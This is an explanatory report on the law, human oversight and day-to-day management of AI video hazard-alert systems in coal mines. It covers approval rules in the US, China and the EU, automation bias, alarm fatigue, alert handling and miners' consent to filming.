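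In December 2024, MSHA accepted eight consensus standards that manufacturers can use as alternatives to its own requirements for motor-driven equipment and accessories, according to MSHA's *Testing, Evaluation, and Approval of Electric Motor-Driven Mine Equipment and Accessories* (2024). The EU has a separate approval law, the ATEX directive, in which category M1 covers mining equipment that must keep working in an explosive atmosphere and M2 covers equipment that the mine switches off when one forms.

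None of these approvals measures how well a model detects people or hazards, so a supplier can truthfully call a camera "approved for underground coal mines" even if the VLM processing its images misses half the miners.

### China

China's binding rules include the State Council's regulations on coal-mine work safety (煤矿安全生产条例), in force since May 2024, and the revised technical safety rules for coal mines (煤矿安全规程), in force since February 2026. The technical rules require methane monitoring that cuts the power automatically. Electrical equipment used underground also needs a mining safety mark.

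Official policy on AI is mainly about adoption. Zhang reports that the five-year plan of August 2026 calls for upgrades at mines that are prone to disasters or have had major accidents. It also seeks breakthroughs in "autonomous decision-making". These are development goals and do not permit a video model to replace a required sensor.

China's Work Safety Law, which is not specific to mining, could matter as soon as a mine installs AI video. It forbids companies to switch off or damage monitoring and alarm equipment that directly concerns production safety, or to falsify its data. This ban clearly covers a methane sensor. It may not cover a VLM that sends occasional suggestions to a supervisor, but the argument that it does is stronger if the mine relies on the VLM for alarms. A mine should determine whether the ban applies to its system before turning off a camera that produces too many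 false alerts.

### When an alert system becomes a safety component in the EU

The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the EU's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its definition of a safety component includes software. Broadly, the software must be sold separately, serve a safety function, and endanger people if it fails, and the machine must be able to run without it. Software that a supplier sells to stop a loader when someone steps in front of it would probably qualify, but a tool for searching last month's footage would not.

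The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This requirement clearly covers a model that keeps learning underground, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose training ended before sale, as with most VLMs.

The AI Act overlaps with this law. As adopted in 2024, it classes an AI safety component as high-risk if the relevant product law requires an outside assessment. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Negotiators disagreed over how the two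 laws should divide the duties for machinery, so suppliers need to check the amended text.

An alert system can also be high-risk without being a safety component. The high-risk uses that the Act lists directly include monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour. A system like MonitorVLM, which flags a miner without a helmet or with a phone, could qualify if managers use its records to assess individuals. The earlier deadline would then apply, even if the system never stops a machine.

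The law is least settled for a fixed camera that raises a fire alarm in a roadway. The camera isn't part of any particular machine, so the Machinery Regulation may not cover it. But the AI Act's original definition of a safety component also includes parts of an AI system whose failure endangers people, and miners who rely on the alarm would be in danger if it failed. Suppliers can call the camera "advisory" in the contract, but that label becomes hard to defend if they advertise it as fire protection or the mine removes other detectors because of it.

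## Human oversight of hazard alerts

Suppliers usually call a system "advisory" because a person checks its alerts before anyone acts on them. How much protection this check adds depends on what the reviewer sees and how long they have to look at it.

### What a reviewer can catch

A reviewer who sees only alerts can reject false ones but cannot find hazards that the model missed. Suppose a model detects 90 of 100 hazards and raises 1,000 false alerts. The reviewer confirms 95% of the true alerts and rejects 90% of the false ones. Precision rises from 8% to 46%, but recall falls from 90% to 85.5% because the reviewer dismisses a few real hazards.

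In MonitorVLM-v2, Wu and colleagues try to recover some misses by showing reviewers more of the model's uncertain cases. The model gives a probability p to each of the 35 rules and to "no violation", and the software calculates the entropy:

H = −Σ p × log p

H measures how widely the model spreads its probability across answers, and is zero when one answer has all of it. If H is below 0.001, which requires a probability of roughly 99.99% for one answer, the reviewer sees only that answer. Otherwise, the reviewer sees the three most likely answers. On the 862 test events, the single answers were right in 602 cases and the lists of three included the right answer in another 247, leaving 13 errors.

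That result looks too good to rely on. The model's top answer was right in exactly 602 events overall, so the threshold would have had to separate its correct answers from its errors almost perfectly. The count also seems to depend on the expert always picking the right answer from the three. No reviewer sees the frames that the live system discards before they reach the VLM.

Finding the remaining misses requires evidence that does not come from the model, such as gas and proximity sensors, patrols, and samples of footage that raised no alert. Random samples are better for estimating the miss rate than for catching individual hazards. If 1 unflagged clip in 1,000 contains a missed hazard, a reviewer who watches 300 clips a week has a 26% chance of seeing at least one that week, and would need to watch about 3,000 clips for a 95% chance. Reviewers can find misses faster by choosing clips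 from around the time of a sensor alarm or a reported near miss, or clips where tag data shows a miner in view but the model detected nobody.

### Why people miss things on screen

Staff cannot realistically watch every camera instead of relying on alerts. Before the Jiangzhuang coal mine in Shandong installed an automated system, its staff had to monitor about 30 screens around the clock, according to Mining Technology's *Chinese surveillance firm supplies smart CCTV to improve mining safety*. Shandong Energy's mines average more than 800 cameras each, Global Times reports. Looking at 800 views for ten seconds each would take one operator 2.2 hours. Attention also fades during monotonous work, and *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which people's detection of targets fell by 15% within 30 minutes.

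People can also overlook something obvious while they concentrate on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014) asked 171 people to watch security footage and describe anything suspicious aloud. During a staged quarrel and drug deal, a woman appeared in the background for nine seconds, either leaving a parcel on the ground or wearing a pirate costume. Fifty-five percent of viewers missed the woman with the parcel, and 79% missed the pirate. Soldiers who regularly monitored cameras were as vulnerable as civilians. The footage was clear enough, since all 20 viewers in a pilot test who knew what to look for saw it.

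An operator who is checking a helmet alert could overlook smoke in the same frame. Models can have a similar weakness. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when given a specific task, leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. According to the paper, a person who trusts such a model is poorly placed to notice the omission. A mine can reduce this risk by asking the model about each serious hazard separately, though each added question could also produce a false alert.

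People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a simulated luggage-screening experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, cited by Näsholm and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. A reviewer whose alerts are nearly all false may therefore dismiss a larger share of the true ones.

### Automation bias

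Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. It leads people to accept wrong alerts and overlook problems the system did not flag. Little of the evidence on automation bias comes from camera control rooms. *Advancements In Crowd-Monitoring System* (2023) notes a lack of methods for measuring how well camera operators and automated systems perform together. Most experiments come from medicine and the military, where people also search for rare signs in ambiguous pictures or sounds.

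*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions greatly reduced radiologists' accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

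Other experiments found smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found an automation bias rate of about 7% in pathology. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but there were few cases, and the pressure may have made the errors worse. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate of switching to an incorrect AI recommendation was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among West Point cadets. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. These percentages are not directly comparable with the mammography results because the studies measured different things.

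Results also depend on who takes part in the experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing their usual work found weak or no evidence of the bias. This is a reason to doubt that the larger figures apply to experienced mine staff, but the radiologists in the mammography experiment were also doing a familiar kind of work.

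A reviewer may also have to notice that the whole system has started to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians, including final-year medical students, who classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The physicians were told that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

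The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. They overruled the AI in more than half of the last ten cases, but still did worse than unaided physicians on the same recordings. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly, 37.5% said they had noticed changes.

Half of the physicians had to record their own judgement before they saw the AI's, a common proposal for preventing automation bias. It did not help; in the last ten cases, this group scored 52% and the other group scored 65%. The researchers suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy may have led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Mine operators should therefore not rely on reviewers to notice a failing model, and should avoid putting a supplier's accuracy figure on the alert screen.

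Small details of the interface can also affect whether reviewers catch errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. If a reviewer can confirm an alert with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the form encourages them to confirm false alerts.

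### Do highlighted regions help?

A box around the suspected hazard helps when it is in the right place but can be worse than no box when it is in the wrong place. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, asked people to find faulty bars in pictures of chocolate moulds. Participants always saw whether a simulated AI had detected a fault, and in half of the trials they also saw a box around the supposed fault. In the second experiment, all the faults were hard to see.

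| Participants' error rate | First experiment, no box | First experiment, box | Second experiment, no box | Second experiment, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI found the fault and boxed it correctly | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| AI reported a fault but boxed the wrong place | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| AI missed the fault, so drew no box | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. Eye tracking in the first experiment showed that misplaced boxes did harm because participants checked the boxed area, saw nothing wrong there and often stopped searching. With a misplaced box, they spent 0.7 seconds looking at the rest of the mould, compared with 1.2 seconds without a box.

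Boxes were still useful overall. In the second experiment, a correct box cut errors by 30.8 percentage points and a misplaced one raised them by 24.8. If those effects stay the same, showing boxes when a fault is present reduces errors as long as fewer than about 55% are misplaced. Mines should measure how often their own model misplaces boxes before they display them, because general VLMs placed boxes very badly in SmokeBench.

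Cues may also fail to improve detection. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 trained military personnel who searched sonar images of the sea floor for dangerous objects. The personnel found 79.4% of the main targets when software circled likely ones and 78.7% when it did not. They accepted about a quarter of the wrong circles and rejected about a fifth of the correct ones, which cancelled much of the possible benefit.

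The same people repeated the task with the circles through a night without sleep. Their detection rate held steady, but their confidence became less predictive of whether they were right. They also finished in 73 minutes instead of 103. Nobody did the task without the circles while exhausted, so the study does not show whether the circles prevented a decline.

Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced a model, produce a similar pattern. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people who read X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate after seeing a correct AI verdict with a heatmap, and 4.8 points less accurate after an incorrect one (9.6 points for students). The heatmap evidently did not let them reliably tell good advice from bad. Written explanations may be even more persuasive, because fluent language can make an answer sound more certain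 than it is, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

People may also think a detection box means more than it does. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed participants a simulated AI that highlighted people near railway tracks. Although the instructions stated that the AI could not judge danger, participants' ratings depended most on where people stood relative to the tracks. A control-room operator might similarly assume that a system that outlines miners near a loader also identifies which of them are in the loader's path.

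### Alarm fatigue and the number of alerts

Alarm fatigue is a decline in how quickly or reliably people respond when alarms are frequent and mostly false or unimportant. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment by Dixon and Wickens in which people operating a simulated drone responded less well to alerts from a system with many false alarms. They also cite Madhavan and colleagues, who found that errors on easy cases are especially damaging to trust. A model that reports a person where anyone can see an empty roadway may lose its operators' trust even if it does well on difficult frames.

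HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes explosions at an Australian gas plant that killed two people and injured eight in September 1998. Investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day. During one incident there were 8,500, about 12 a minute.

The process industries have published benchmarks for a manageable alarm load. Reising and Montgomery (2005) cite a recommendation from a guide by EEMUA, an association of engineering equipment users, of less than one alarm every ten minutes on average in normal operation. About a third of the 37 operator consoles in their study met it. The fourth edition of the guide is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). According to Chemical Engineering, the guide and two related standards set 12 new alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. These benchmarks cover all of an operator's alarms, so a mine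 has to count the VLM's alerts together with those from gas sensors, fans and conveyors.

A mine that sampled 77 cameras once a minute for an eight-hour shift would collect 77 × 60 × 8 = 36,960 samples. In the first MonitorVLM test, Wu and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 15%. At that rate, the mine would get about 5,500 false alerts per shift. That is 11.6 a minute, almost the rate in the gas-plant incident, and would give one reviewer 5.2 seconds for each alert.

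A limit of one alarm every ten minutes allows 48 in an eight-hour shift. Even if the reviewer had no other alarms, the false-alarm rate could be no higher than 48 / 36,960, or 0.13%. With the higher limit of 12 alarms an hour, it could be no higher than 0.26%.

| Cameras and sampling | False alerts per shift at 15% | False-alarm rate that allows 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 77 cameras, once a minute | 5,544 | 0.13% |
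| 77 cameras, every 10 seconds | 33,264 | 0.022% |
| 800 cameras, once a minute | 57,600 | 0.013% |

The calculation assumes that nearly all samples are free of hazards, that one reviewer handles every alert, and that the 15% rate carries over from a small test set to ordinary footage. The last assumption is the weakest. Sampling once a minute also keeps the load artificially low. At that interval, a person who walks in front of a loader for ten seconds has a one-in-six chance of being in a sampled frame, so a system that protects people near vehicles has to sample far more often.

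#### Merging repeated alerts

Software can combine repeated alerts with the same cause. If a parked loader's headlamp sets off a false smoke alert every minute for two hours, the reviewer should get one alert instead of 120. If false alerts come in runs of 20 on average, merging reduces 5,544 false alerts to 277, or about one every 1.7 minutes. Reducing them to 48 would require runs that last almost two hours on average. Merging therefore helps most with persistent errors on fixed objects and hardly at all with isolated errors.

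Merging repeated alerts can hide a new hazard. If an alert for "person near loader" is still open when a second miner arrives, the software may treat the new detection as a repeat. The mine should merge alerts only when the camera, hazard and region all match, and reopen an alert when the number of people or the size of the smoke plume changes.

Another option is to send an alert only after two positive samples in a row. If errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 15% to 0.15², or 2.25%, which is about 830 alerts per shift. But a recall of 90% would fall to 81%, and at one sample a minute the alert would come a minute later. Errors on the same scene are rarely independent, so false alerts would fall by less than this.

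A mine can reduce operators' workload by reserving alarms for events that need an immediate response. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. A worn sign or an untidy walkway can go into a daily report instead.

True alerts would still be rare even if a mine met the benchmark, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. The MonitorVLM-v2 trial found 96 confirmed violations on ten cameras in four months. At the same rate, 77 cameras would produce about two per eight-hour shift. If a reviewer also received 48 false alerts, the prevalence of true alerts would be 4%. In the luggage experiment, people missed 16% of targets at a prevalence of 10% and 30% at a prevalence of 1%. Judging a single alert is easier than searching a cluttered bag, so the miss rate may well be lower, but a mine should measure it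 by mixing known events into the queue.

### Rules for review and escalation

The model may add an alert but may never cancel or delay an alarm from a certified sensor. Carbon monoxide sensors also respond to diesel exhaust and blasting, and a camera can help explain these false alarms, but only after the required response has begun, because coal may be heating out of sight even when the picture looks clear. If a sensor often trips for harmless reasons, engineers can move it or review its settings through the mine's normal procedure.

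The reviewer should see the original frames from before and after the alert, the region the model marked, and the latest readings from nearby sensors. These take longer to examine than a cropped picture, and a prominent box around the marked region can narrow the reviewer's search. Showing the full frame first and adding the box a moment later may reduce that effect, although Schlicker and colleagues' result suggests that judging first is not guaranteed to help. Sensor readings are especially useful because they don't share the camera's errors. The original frames also help the reviewer avoid relying on false details added by enhancement software.

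Some alerts, such as one for a person in front of a moving loader, cannot wait for a reviewer. The system should respond to these immediately with a protective step, such as warning the driver, and the reviewer should then decide whether to end or escalate it. False alerts will sometimes interrupt work, and drivers who get too many warnings will ignore them. The mine should therefore limit automatic steps to a few urgent hazards for which site tests have shown a low false-alarm rate, and choose steps that are safe when the alert is wrong. If the step stops the machine, the model is being used in the most demanding of the four roles described earlier and needs the evidence required for that role.

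Someone on every shift must have the authority to withdraw people without asking a manager first. An operator who has to justify every stop will tend to wait for more evidence while a fire grows. The drawback is that an inexperienced operator may stop production over a patch of steam. The mine can give the authority in writing, protect anyone who uses it in good faith, and treat unnecessary withdrawals as a fault in the system to fix.

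The rules also need a time limit so that an alert doesn't wait because the reviewer is on the telephone. For example, if nobody answers a fire alert within 30 seconds, it could go to a second person, and after 60 seconds the mine could treat it as real. If unanswered alerts often lead to needless evacuations, the mine has too few reviewers or too many alerts.

*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, credits a low-integrity alarm with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10, provided that the operator takes the right action. This is equivalent to the alarm failing at least one time in ten. Alerts from a VLM could easily do worse. If the model detects 90% of hazards, the reviewer confirms 95% of those, and the warning reaches people in time in 95% of the confirmed cases, the whole chain works 81% of the time, which reduces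 risk by a factor of about 5.

### Checking the system in daily use

Every alert should leave a record of what the model reported, what the reviewer decided and what turned out to be there. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. These records make it possible to count how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result. Recording response times can help too. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people handle faults in a simulated chemical plant. Some measures from the simulator's logs, which covered reaction times, silenced alarms and the procedures people opened, helped predict whether an operator would respond correctly. Staff may fear that managers will use such logs against them, and may then confirm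 doubtful alerts to be safe. Reporting results by shift and camera instead of by person reduces that pressure.

A log of alerts does not contain the hazards a model missed, and this can distort later training. Yunding's mining model learns from suspected anomalies that local technicians and experts have checked, according to 大众日报. MonitorVLM-v2 stores verified violations and corrected false alarms for retraining. Both methods can teach a model to raise fewer false alarms, but neither gives it examples of hazards it overlooked completely. The mine has to add those from patrols, sensor records, staged events and sampled footage.

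Since reviewers may not notice a gradual failure, the software should check for one automatically. It can usefully track the number of people detected on each camera, which does not depend on rare hazards. Suppose a camera normally records ten passing miners a day. If their arrivals are independent, the chance of two or fewer on a normal day is about 0.3%. With 77 such cameras, a warning triggered by two or fewer detections would give a false alarm about every five days. Miners often walk in groups, which makes low counts more common, so the mine should set the limit from each camera's history. A low count may be due to a holiday or a dirty lens, and someone can check by looking at the picture.

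The mine also needs a fallback for when a camera, the network or the model fails. Chang and Li, in *Research and development of general technical specifications for video surveillance systems*, propose that video systems in Chinese coal mines automatically check their own picture quality. If a check finds a fault, or the model's output is "cannot judge", the mine must immediately alert the people who rely on that camera. It can then send a patrol, slow the vehicles or stop work until the camera is working again.

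Falling back on manual patrols is hard if the mine has already cut the staff who would do them. 大众日报 reports that AI monitoring of the main conveyors at the Xinglongzhuang mine can reduce on-site and inspection staff by at least 18 people. Before making such a cut, a mine should decide who would take over if the system failed at night, and practise the handover with the system switched off. If it cannot staff the patrols, its remaining option during a failure is to stop the conveyor.

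### Miners' consent and the use of footage for discipline

A system that watches for hazards usually watches workers as well. The director of the dispatch office at Jiangzhuang told Mining Technology that the mine has to respond to employees who do not follow authorised procedures as well as to faulty machines. Shandong Energy's rule is "no video, no work", according to Global Times. Under such a rule, a miner cannot refuse filming without giving up the shift, so a signed consent form is weak evidence that the miner agrees. Miners have more influence when their representatives negotiate the terms before installation than when each miner is given a form to sign.

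Workers may resist monitoring by software more than monitoring by people. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* reports this effect. In one experiment, 157 people generated ideas on a video call while either an algorithm or a person supposedly watched them. Miners might be more accepting because they know the dangers that cameras may prevent. But if they expect punishment, they may avoid the cameras or stop reporting near misses, and the mine would lose information it needs to find the model's errors.

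Alerts are also poor evidence of misconduct. MonitorVLM-v2 wrongly flagged more than half of the test events that contained no violation. A mine that disciplined people based on such alerts would punish some who had done nothing wrong. Human review does not fully solve this, because automation bias also affects the reviewer.

Managers can reasonably reply that they cannot ignore dangerous behaviour once they have seen it. At Deer Run, for example, operators stored their proximity devices inside the machine. A complete ban on using footage could leave a known danger in place. A narrower agreement could let supervisors step in immediately to stop the danger, but allow discipline only for serious, deliberate acts it names, such as disabling a gas sensor. The miner should be able to see and challenge the original footage, and an investigator should look for other evidence.

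The agreement should also limit who can search the recordings and how long the mine keeps footage that shows no incident. Engineers need some ordinary footage to measure misses and retrain the model, but they rarely need to know who is in it. They can blur faces and remove names from most of these clips if they check that the blurring does not hide helmets or other details the model must recognise.
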